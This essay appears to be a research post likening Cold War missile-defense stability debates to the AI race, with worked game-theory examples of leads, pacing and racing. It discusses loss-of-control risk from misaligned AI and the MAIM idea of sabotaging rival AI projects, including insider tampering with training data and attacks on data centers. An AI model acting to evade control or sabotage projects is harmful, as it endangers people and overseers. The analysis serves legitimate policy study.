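Dean Wilkening and Ken Watman examined the same problem in a separate RAND study, *Strategic Defenses and First-Strike Stability* (1986), and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran similar calculations. One of the Livermore researchers, Chrzanowski, warned in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991) that such models addressed "only a rather narrow class" of questions about stability. He thought the detailed results mattered less than the nearly self-evident lesson that nuclear forces should be hard to destroy. In *Studying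 First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), Davis focused instead on how leaders decide.

Kent's index measures how much a country would gain by striking first if war came. Nobody knows how much more likely war becomes when the index falls from, say, 0.7 to 0.5, so the index does not provide the proof that Chapline said was missing.

### Which shields might unsettle a crisis

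In part of its 1985 study, the Office of Technology Assessment examined crisis stability at four levels of defense. It assumed that both superpowers had similar shields that performed as specified.

At the lowest level, a shield protects some land-based missiles. The agency thought this should help stability, because an attacker could be less sure of destroying those missiles. But the victim's surviving missiles would have to get past the attacker's shield, so equal defenses could still reduce total retaliation.

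The danger was greatest at the second level, where a shield could protect either most land-based missiles or many cities, but not both. After a first strike, an attacker could use its whole shield to protect its cities. In the worst case, each side might have a chance of surviving by striking first, "and only by striking first".

Stability improved again with better shields. If both sides could protect most of their missiles but many of their cities remained vulnerable to a concentrated attack, striking first would achieve little and retaliation would still be terrible. If the shields stopped almost everything, neither side would have much reason to strike first, although someone might smuggle a bomb into a city. The agency worried that the superpowers might spend many years at the second level before reaching anything better, and that a crisis could occur in that time.

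A shield that protects only cities leaves its owner's missiles exposed, so in a crisis the owner may want to fire them before losing them. The agency thought the Soviet Union might build such a shield by expanding its existing defense of Moscow.

Unequal shields could also make war more likely, even if the country with the better one did not intend to attack. If the Soviet Union thought an American shield could stop nearly everything that survived an American first strike, it might attack early to limit its own losses or wear down the shield. The agency added that an American advantage could help stability if Soviet leaders were convinced that the United States would never strike first. Declared American policy already ruled out a preemptive strike, so this benefit depended on whether Soviet leaders believed that policy.

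The agency did not say whether missile defense would make crises safer or more dangerous overall, because it judged the problem too complex to settle in its study. The answer depended on the weapons both sides deployed in response, on air and civil defenses, and on what each side's leaders believed about the other's plans.

### The case for partial defenses

American missile silos were vulnerable, and supporters of partial defenses began their case there. The Defense Department estimated in 1985 that part of the Soviet force of SS-18 missiles, the largest Soviet type, could destroy more than 80 percent of the silos. Defending them would force an attacker to use many more warheads and would leave more American missiles to retaliate. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that this could help stability, though analysts disputed how much. Those who thought submarines and bombers already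 deterred an attack saw little to gain from defending silos.

The Heritage Foundation also argued that the uncertainty created by missile defenses would make Soviet leaders more careful in a crisis, because military planners are usually cautious. The same caution could make a country doubt that its own retaliation would work. The Office of Technology Assessment also thought that uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed might discourage either side from risking one in a crisis, but encourage both to build more weapons beforehand.

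Bernard Grossman told the Partisan Review panel that the first-strike advantage might persuade both countries to cut their arsenals, though he admitted that leaky shields might be more destabilizing. Fetter calculated that limited shields become more dangerous as arsenals shrink, which would be hard to reconcile with Grossman's hope unless the cuts removed the weapons best suited to destroying silos.

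Some supporters objected to the usual idea of stability. Colin Gray, president of the National Institute for Public Policy, argued that a stable balance would let the United States start using nuclear weapons in expectation of gain, deter the Soviet Union from escalating, and limit the damage to itself. Gray wanted to deter Soviet aggression, including against allies, and a United States that could never credibly use its weapons might fail to do that. Kent acknowledged the conflict in the RAND memoir, writing that stability relieves the pressure to strike first in a deep crisis, while protecting allies depends partly on Soviet fear that a war would escalate out of control.

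The third main argument for partial defense was that it could stop small attacks, such as an accidental launch or one by a single commander. Kent and Thaler were open to such a limited shield, but Fetter was more skeptical, because a defense against small attacks has to be nearly perfect. If a submarine commander fired 100 warheads and the shield stopped 90, the other ten could still destroy New York, Chicago and Washington. A shield good enough to prevent that would also stop much of a ragged retaliation after a first strike. Fetter preferred to put better locks on the weapons and add devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. These measures would be cheaper and would leave retaliation intact.

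The two sides were often arguing about different kinds of shields. The supporters' strongest argument is for defending silos and command centers, which protects a country's ability to retaliate. The critics' argument applies most clearly to a nationwide shield that can protect cities from retaliation after a first strike. Fetter also made an exception for defenses that protect troops and bases from shorter-range missiles.

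The distinction between defending silos and defending the whole country is harder to maintain in practice. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the Soviet Union might treat a silo defense as the start of a nationwide system unless the United States designed it so that its limited purpose was unmistakable. Fetter noted that once a country has the factories and sensors for a limited shield, expanding it mostly means building more interceptors.

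### How rivals have responded to American defenses

Rivals have often responded to missile defenses by improving their offensive weapons, sometimes before the defenses were built. While the United States and the Soviet Union were developing their first missile defenses in the mid-1960s, China began work on a larger intercontinental missile, multiple warheads, decoys and jamming equipment. According to Fetter, China also began developing an orbital weapon that would travel partway around the Earth before descending on its target.

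Soviet officials said they would respond to SDI in the same way. In 1985 General Nikolai Chervov told reporters that the Soviet Union would increase its offensive weapons and take some defensive measures. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether such statements were purely propaganda, but it found general agreement that the Soviet Union would at least start by trying to restore its offensive strength. The Soviet Union had the factories to do so. In 1984 it produced 100 intercontinental missiles and 200 submarine-launched ones, while NATO countries produced no intercontinental missiles and 80 submarine-launched ones.

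SDI never led to a working shield, so nobody learned whether the Soviet Union would have carried out the threat. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty cutting their strategic weapons. Supporters credited SDI with bringing Soviet negotiators back to arms talks in the mid-1980s, while Kent recalled that it complicated the talks. The end of the Cold War makes it hard to say how much either effect mattered.

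In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and said Russia had developed them in response to the United States' withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and to American missile defenses. The missile and the drone would both avoid the path American interceptors are built to cover. Putin also had domestic reasons to show off new weapons a few weeks before an election, but the design of these two fits his explanation.

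China's recent arsenal expansion may have causes other than fear of an American first strike backed by missile defenses, the cause Bunn emphasizes. Accurate American weapons could cause much of that fear even without a shield, and China may also want a larger arsenal for status or for a conflict over Taiwan. It is therefore hard to tell how many of its new missiles are a response to missile defense.

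### The debate over Golden Dome

Trump's January 2025 order called for a shield against major powers as well as rogue states. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called the program deeply destabilizing. The first stage, planned for 2028, is much narrower than the shield described in the order.

That stage is partly meant to protect American leaders, so it has something in common with the silo defenses that supporters favored in the 1980s. If leaders and their communications survive, an attacker cannot count on preventing retaliation. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a modest defense could do much for a command system that was not already built to withstand attack. Critics worry more about the stages planned for the 2030s, because those could eventually threaten Russia's or China's ability to retaliate.

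Supporters of missile defense now argue that leaving the United States exposed is dangerous. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation report, argues that any two of the United States, Russia and China could together gain first-strike superiority over the third. He also warns that enemies might think they could aim an attack so carefully that a largely defenseless United States would be deterred from responding. He recommends giving up mutual vulnerability and building missile defenses and more options for offensive strikes.

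Peters identifies a problem that the two-country models of the 1980s left out. But his remedy combines a shield with a greater ability to strike, the two things that worried Kent and DeValk. If the main concern is that a combined Russian and Chinese attack could destroy American forces, protecting those forces would address it with less threat to other countries' ability to retaliate.

NIPP (2025), the institute that Gray once led, says the United States has deliberately left itself open to attack by large nuclear powers because a strong shield might provoke Russia and China into building more weapons and might make them feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The evidence for these two effects is very different.

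### What the record shows about decisions to strike first

There is good evidence for the first effect, even where the share due to missile defense is uncertain. No nuclear-armed country has struck first because of a missile shield. This does little to support Chapline, because no country has had to make the clever briefer's choice and the critics' argument hasn't been tested under the conditions where it is strongest. Kent's sinkhole begins with shields that can stop thousands of warheads, while the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles.

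Other history suggests that leaders do not always respond to fear of attack by striking first. Fetter recalls that Stalin ignored warnings of a German attack in 1941 because he feared that defensive preparations might anger Hitler. The Soviet Union suffered terribly because he waited. Khrushchev chose to keep his forces at low readiness during the Cuban missile crisis. Neither leader had a shield that seemed likely to make striking first much safer, so these cases do not show what a leader with one would do.

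An arms buildup can also change the incentive to strike first. If a country responds to a shield by sending more submarines to sea, its retaliation becomes harder to stop. Kent's calculations supported this, and he wanted leaders to regard putting forces on alert early in a crisis as stabilizing. Fetter worried about keeping more weapons ready to fire every day, because that allows more accidents, unauthorized launches and misunderstandings. A rival's response could therefore make a deliberate first strike less attractive but an accidental war more likely.

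## What corresponds to the shield, the first strike and the retaliation in AI development

A leaky missile shield works better after its owner strikes first, because the enemy has fewer warheads left to retaliate with. A partial alignment method would reward moving first in a similar way only if moving first made the method more useful, for example by giving a developer time to apply it.

Applying an alignment method may mean retraining a system, testing whether the training worked, and starting again if it did not. A developer can take the time to do this without being overtaken only if its rival is far enough behind. The parts of the two arguments match as follows.

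| Nuclear war | AI development |
|---|---|
| A leaky shield | A partial alignment method |
| A first strike | A move that opens a lead |
| A full attack, too large for the shield | A close rival, which leaves no time to apply the method |
| Ragged retaliation, which the shield can mostly stop | A distant rival, which leaves enough time |
| Damage from the warheads that still get through | The risk of loss of control that remains |

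A company can take the lead without force by buying more chips, hiring more researchers or testing its systems less. A government can also hold a rival back, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips or sabotaging the rival's data centers. Either way, the rival puts less pressure on the leader.

### What a nine-month lead is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation of AI carries a 40 percent risk of loss of control. A new alignment method would cut the risk to 15 percent, but the developer would have to pause for six months to apply it, while its rival does not stop for safety.

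A developer nine months ahead of its rival can use the method and still finish three months before it. With a lead of only one month, it would finish five months after its rival if it used the method, so to be first it would have to skip the method and accept the 40 percent risk. For a developer that insists on being first, the longer lead therefore lowers the risk by 25 percentage points.

Before the method existed, both developers would have faced the same 40 percent risk, so a longer lead would not have made either safer. A longer lead would also add no safety if a method were complete and instant, because even the developer with a one-month lead could use it. This rise and fall in the safety benefit of a longer lead resembles the missile case, where the reward for striking first is greatest when shields are of middling quality. But the cause is different, as a few more hypothetical methods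 show.

| Alignment method | Risk with a nine-month lead | Risk with a one-month lead | Safety gained from the longer lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Cuts risk to 15%, takes twelve months | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Cuts risk to 15%, takes six months | 15% | 40% | 25 points |
| Cuts risk to 15%, takes two weeks | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Removes the risk, takes six months | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
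| Removes the risk instantly | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A perfect missile shield leaves no reward for striking first, but a perfect alignment method that takes six months to apply makes a long lead more valuable than an equally slow partial method would. If a partial method takes only two weeks, a long lead adds no safety. The incentive to gain a long lead comes from methods that are too slow for a close race but fast enough for a developer with a comfortable lead, however much risk they leave. Making a method quicker to apply could therefore weaken the incentive even if the method became no more effective.

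The example also treats the method as all or nothing. If its benefit built up evenly over the six months, a developer with a one-month lead could get about 4 of the 25 points, and the longer lead would add about 21. If most of the benefit came in the first few weeks, the longer lead would add much less.

### The case for building a lead

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depended on using up part of a lead in this way. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. He meant doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He also expected the United States to use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

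Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He thought well-enforced controls on chip exports to China could give the United States a lead of one or two years. Democracies could then use part of that lead to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached that point at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

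Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. According to the paper, the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The paper argued that a neck-and-neck race would put pressure on companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor these policies, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

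A lead would have done little for safety in 2023. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense then because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He runs an AI company and nobody has measured the benefit, but his judgment fits the pattern in the table, where time becomes valuable once developers know how to use it.

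A country's lead may not give any of its companies time to spare. If American developers are 18 months ahead of China but within a month of each other, one that stops for six months will lose its place to another. Export controls cannot solve this problem. In 2025 Amodei was "quite skeptical" that companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risks, because AI is so valuable commercially. In his 2026 plan, he asks them to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though he acknowledges that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.

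The months between two countries' best models may also be a poor measure of how long the leader can stop without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can do at once. A leader with that advantage might recover lost months quickly, so pacing could slow the United States little or not at all overall. Parrack also considers that this could go wrong if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, or if export controls failed while the United States was slowing down.

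### How winning a lead can use up the time

Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that a race would probably shorten the time the world has to work on alignment and divert money from safety research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. A country could then gain its nine months by giving up a longer period in which everyone could have worked on alignment.

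This objection applies much more to sprinting than to holding a rival back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the dangerous generation of AI is 36 months away at the current pace, and that researchers need 30 months to invent the alignment method. If a developer gains a nine-month lead by slowing its rival, the method already exists when the developer reaches that generation at month 36, and it can spend six months applying it. If the developer gains the same lead by sprinting and gets there at month 24, it has to wait six months for the method and then spend another six applying it. That takes twelve months, but the rival catches up after nine.

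The example assumes that a faster race does not speed up safety research. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that it might, since researchers learn more from capable systems than from weak ones. If the sprint also brought the method forward to month 27, the developer would need exactly nine months and would finish at the same time as its rival. So the case for sprinting depends on whether alignment research keeps up with capability, while the case for slowing a rival depends on it much less.

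*chanamessinger's shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a related distinction. A US lead gained mainly through information security, which stops rivals from stealing research and models, would add little risk, while staying ahead through faster research risks creating and accelerating a race.

Some observers worry that export controls meant to hold China back will push Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that finding such methods also takes a lot of computing power, so China's shortage of it limits this work too. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

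Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes part of the objection to sprinting. He thinks a leading company has more power to pull others toward safe practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, some developers are willing to give up some of their lead. But whenever a company builds a lead to give it up later, its competitors have a reason to speed up now.

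*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner did not adequately consider a pause and was too pessimistic about international collaboration. A joint pause would give developers time without requiring any of them to be far ahead. In the worked example, if both developers stopped for six months, the one that was a month ahead could apply the method and keep its lead.

### Sabotage as retaliation

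So far the rival has responded only by trying to catch up, but it could also attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers will sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving one country control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

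A rival would have reason to attack because the leader could either lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to begin with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as extorting an insider into tampering with training data. It could then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, followed by missile strikes on data centers. The last step would be wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

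They also draw a lesson from the ABM Treaty, but they compare missile shields to data centers hardened against attack, not to alignment. The treaty left each country's cities open to retaliation, and they similarly want countries to agree not to fortify their largest AI projects. They think fortification would be impractical anyway. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees would remain a threat.

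This conflicts with the safer way of gaining a lead. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who favor MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it without using missiles. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) But the same openings would let rivals steal models and shrink the lead, so a country that reassures its rivals this way cannot easily protect its lead through secrecy.

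Several critics have questioned whether the threat of sabotage can deter anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to the main objections. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had argued that a country gains little by giving in to the threat, because it loses about as much by halting its own program as by having a rival destroy it. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, would leave an attacker far worse off than if it had never attacked.

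Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centers. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, especially a fully automated cycle in which AI systems design their successors. If it ignored repeated warnings, other countries would know more about its intentions. These effects would slow and steer a race, which is less than mutual assured destruction is supposed to achieve.

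Peter Wildeford and Delaney objected that sabotage lacks the reliability of nuclear retaliation and that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is preemption, in which a country disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, so it depends on neither retaliation nor identifying the attacker. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

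The reply answers the objection, but deterrence by sabotage lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence stable. A country whose missiles can survive an attack can wait to see whether one comes, while a country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterward it may be too late. It must therefore act on suspicion, which brings back the fears Schelling described.

Other critics pressed this weakness. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that countries may not be able to see how far a rival has progressed, and that a sudden breakthrough could take them by surprise. David Abecassis argued that automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this taking months to years. They accept that poor information could cause early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race itself and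 think that clear warnings and inspections would help. Their point about inspections is persuasive. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also advises countries to build up their ability to launch cyberattacks, and it is less clear that countries would become calmer if they did both.

Delaney estimates how likely this is, with China as the possible attacker of an American project. He puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at about 70 percent. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a major war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that MAIM requires several uncertain things to happen together. Delaney adds that Russia may have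 more reason to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Sabotage can serve as the first strike as well as the retaliation. In the worked example, a developer one month ahead that delayed its rival by six months would then be seven months ahead, which is long enough to apply the alignment method. But an attack meant to stop a dangerous AI project could also make it more dangerous. If a trailing rival delayed the leader by six months, the nine-month lead would shrink to three, and the leader could no longer apply the method without falling behind, unless its safety team could keep working while its data centers were down.

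### Where the comparison breaks down

Partial alignment cannot protect a developer from sabotage the way a missile shield protects a country from enemy weapons. An alignment method makes the developer's own system safer, but it would not stop a cyberattack or a missile aimed at a data center. The comparison holds only as an argument about time, because a developer with a lead is not rushed by a rival.

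The one indirect exception is that a developer that could trust its own AI system might use it to build an actual shield. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced AI might design a missile defense that eliminates an enemy's ability to strike back.

Attacking a rival also does not fix a developer's own misaligned system. A first strike immediately reduces the number of warheads that could hit the attacker, but a developer that sabotages its rival still faces a 40 percent risk from its own system until it applies the method. If it uses the lead to increase its advantage instead, it is no safer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. A long lead removes that excuse, but a developer may still be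 careless. The comparison therefore holds only for a developer that would use its lead to improve safety.

Even if stopping a rival gains no time, the leader may have a reason to do it because the rival's system may be dangerous too. Suppose both developers eventually build a system, and each system has an independent 40 percent risk of causing a global catastrophe if no alignment method is used. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 64 percent, and permanently stopping the rival would reduce it to 40 percent, a gain of 24 points. If the leader has used an alignment method to lower its own system's risk to 15 percent, the total risk is 49 percent, and permanently stopping the rival would reduce it to 15 percent, a gain of 34 points.

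Partial alignment makes stopping the rival more valuable here, because the rival's system now accounts for a larger share of the remaining danger. Unlike the reward for a first strike, this gain keeps growing as the leader's method improves, reaching 40 points if the leader's own system is perfectly safe. But if the leader gave the rival its method and the rival applied it, the total risk would fall from 49 percent to 28 percent without an attack.

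Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, so a leader's partial success can also protect its rivals. Countries cannot share missile defenses this way in the middle of a war. Rivals still need enough time to use the published methods. A company that believes it cannot spare even a month will gain little from a method that takes six months to apply.

Because loss of control would harm both sides, a rival can also benefit when the leader has time to be careful. In the worked example, if the first system built determines the outcome for everyone, the rival's risk from loss of control falls from 40 percent to 15 percent when the leader applies the method. The rival would get the same protection whichever side was ahead. Safety alone is therefore a reason to want some careful developer to have a long lead, but a reason to insist on being that developer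 only if the rival would be less careful.

Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese companies are less careful, saying in its 2028 paper that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. A company may run tests without publishing them, so this figure is a better measure of openness than of care. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want the United States to lead because they fear what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI that it *could* control. That reason would remain even if alignment were completely solved.

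A leader that keeps control of its AI can still use it to dominate the rival. Suppose the rival counts loss of control as 100 points of damage and domination by the leader as 20. If the leader goes ahead at 40 percent risk and dominates whenever it keeps control, the rival expects 52 points of damage (40 from loss of control and 12 from domination). If the alignment method cuts the risk to 15 percent, the rival expects 32. But if the rival counts domination as 80 points, the method lowers its expected damage only from 88 to 83. A rival that fears domination this much has almost as strong a motive for sabotage as it would without the method.

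These figures are based on the assumption that the leader would have gone ahead even at a 40 percent risk. If it would have held back at 40 percent but goes ahead at 15 percent, the method raises the rival's expected damage from zero to 32 or 83 points. The method then makes the leader's project safer but leaves the rival worse off, much as a better missile shield could.

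## How a lower risk of disaster can turn restraint into racing

A developer that holds back because its system is dangerous has less reason to do so once the danger falls. If its rivals are holding back for the same reason, making the technology safer can start a race that leaves everyone worse off than before.

### A game between two countries

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled a simple version of this problem in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk.

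The country that finishes first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country also reduces both payoffs by *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse of AI and conflict between great powers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 points (*A*), being second is worth 20 (*B*), and a careful country has a 25 percent chance (*x*) of beating a rival that accelerates. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth a quarter of the 80-point difference, or 20 points. In general, the temptation to accelerate is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the outcome depends on whether it is larger than *c*.

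| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if the shared cost is 30 | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 60 | 60 |
| Acceleration | Restraint | 50 | 70 |
| Restraint | Acceleration | 10 | 30 |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 30 | 50 |

When the shared cost is 30, mutual restraint is stable, because a country that broke away would drop from 60 points to 50. If a partial alignment method cuts the cost by two-thirds, to 10, breaking away raises a country's payoff from 60 to 70, and accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate even though both would do better if neither did. Each gets 50 points, 10 fewer than it had under mutual restraint before the method reduced the danger.

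Both countries lose the most when the cost falls to just under 20, which is low enough to end restraint but leaves each with only about 40 points. Further cuts shrink the loss, and at zero cost both countries race and get 60 points again. As with missile shields, the harm comes from a partly effective solution.

However, mutual acceleration is also stable when the cost is 30, because a country that slowed down alone would fall from 30 points to 10. Two countries already racing would each gain 20 points from the alignment method, so in this game the method does harm only if it ends existing restraint.

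Restraint becomes more fragile even before the shared cost falls below 20. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than 20 divided by the shared cost. That threshold is 50 percent at a cost of 40 and 80 percent at a cost of 25. As in Schelling's burglar example, two players who both prefer a peaceful outcome can miss it because neither trusts the other enough.

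Abraham and colleagues also considered a longer game in which AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn something from their AI in the meantime. Restraint can then survive a low shared cost if careful development earns more in the interim, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. Interim profits protect restraint least when AGI is close, because careful development then needs a larger advantage. With a cost of 10 and a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, careful development has to earn about 1.1 points more per round than breaking away would. If that chance falls to 50 percent, it has to earn 10 points more.

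Other researchers have based their hopes for restraint partly on the risk of disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which countries would cooperate if they trusted each other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, similarly argues that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold now. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a game in which both countries sabotage each other. Adding cumulative risks such as misalignment and misuse to the game could make cooperation possible.

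Better alignment would weaken some of these arguments more than others. Katzke and Futerman worry about war between great powers, damage to liberal democracy and loss of control. An alignment method does little about the first two, so countries that took those dangers seriously would still have reasons to hold back.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The RAND game leaves out safety research, which continues while developers decide how fast to go. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include it in their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written just after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. They use the model to study when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

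In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm goes above it, both face a hazard rate λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the simplest case to start with is a constant hazard that applies as soon as a firm crosses.

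A firm with capability *A*₁, facing a rival with capability *A*₂, earns profit at the rate

profit = exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂)

Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and falls at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the risk of disaster.

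Two firms level at the threshold can pace by developing at speed *g*, which keeps them there. If one firm is ahead, the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model races to catch up while the leader holds back. The follower's racing adds no danger, because only the more capable firm determines how far development has gone beyond the threshold. But the leader loses its whole lead by pacing, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan would use up only part of it.

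### Why there are two cutoffs

With a constant hazard, the outcome depends on where λ falls relative to two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. Firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium, but both firms racing in every situation is not.

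The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race together with two that pace together. Racing makes each firm's capability grow faster by 1 − *g*, and each unit that both firms gain raises profit at the rate α − β, so profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). But racing also brings the hazard λ. If λ is smaller than the extra profit growth, both firms prefer racing together.

Neither firm can then stop the other from racing instead of pacing. If the two start level, a firm that races is sure to do at least as well as it would if both raced, because its own capability determines the danger and its rival can at best keep up with it.

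The upper cutoff depends on whether a firm slightly ahead, at the threshold, would slow down against a rival that races no matter what. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worth it only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α. Above that level, the leader slows down, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

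The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, the profit growth that each firm gains when its rival slows down too. Between them, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a gradually rising hazard, in which a firm at the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races. This difference of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

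### What happens when the hazard falls

In an invented case with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold starts at 1.2. This is higher than both cutoffs, so pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. If two firms both start at the threshold and pace, they face no risk of disaster.

A safety advance then cuts the hazard by two-thirds, to 0.4, but doesn't change how fast the threshold rises. The hazard is now below the lower cutoff, so both firms race. The chance of disaster is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 percent, within one unit of time, 55 percent within two units and 86 percent within five.

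Now suppose safety research also speeds up, so that *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The cutoffs fall to 0.15 and 0.30. The hazard of 0.4 is above both, so pacing is an equilibrium again and universal racing is not.

| Situation | Hazard above the threshold | Speed of safety progress | Cutoffs | Outcome from a level start at the threshold | Chance of disaster in one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
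| Starting point | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Pacing can hold | 0% if both pace |
| Hazard cut | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Only racing | 33% |
| Hazard cut and faster safety progress | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.30 | Pacing can hold | 0% if both pace |

The firms gain very little from the race. For each unit of initial profit, pacing is worth 0.222 to each firm and racing at the lower hazard is worth 0.227, about 2 percent more. They accept an almost certain eventual disaster for this gain because, at a discount rate of 5, profit one time unit away counts for less than a hundredth of profit today.

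Fudenberg and Koh's proof that racing is the only possible outcome from a level start also depends on the high discount rate. It requires the hazard to be below the lower cutoff and *r* + λ to be greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). Here *r* + λ is 5.4 and the right-hand side is 5, so the second condition just holds. With a discount rate of 3 it would fail. Permanent pacing would still be impossible, but the theorem would no longer exclude more complicated arrangements, such as firms taking turns to move ahead.

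Once the hazard is 0.4, the firms prefer racing to pacing, so their race is not a prisoner's dilemma. The losers are people outside the two firms who would suffer from a disaster. In the RAND game, by contrast, both countries would rather return to restraint after the shared cost falls to 10.

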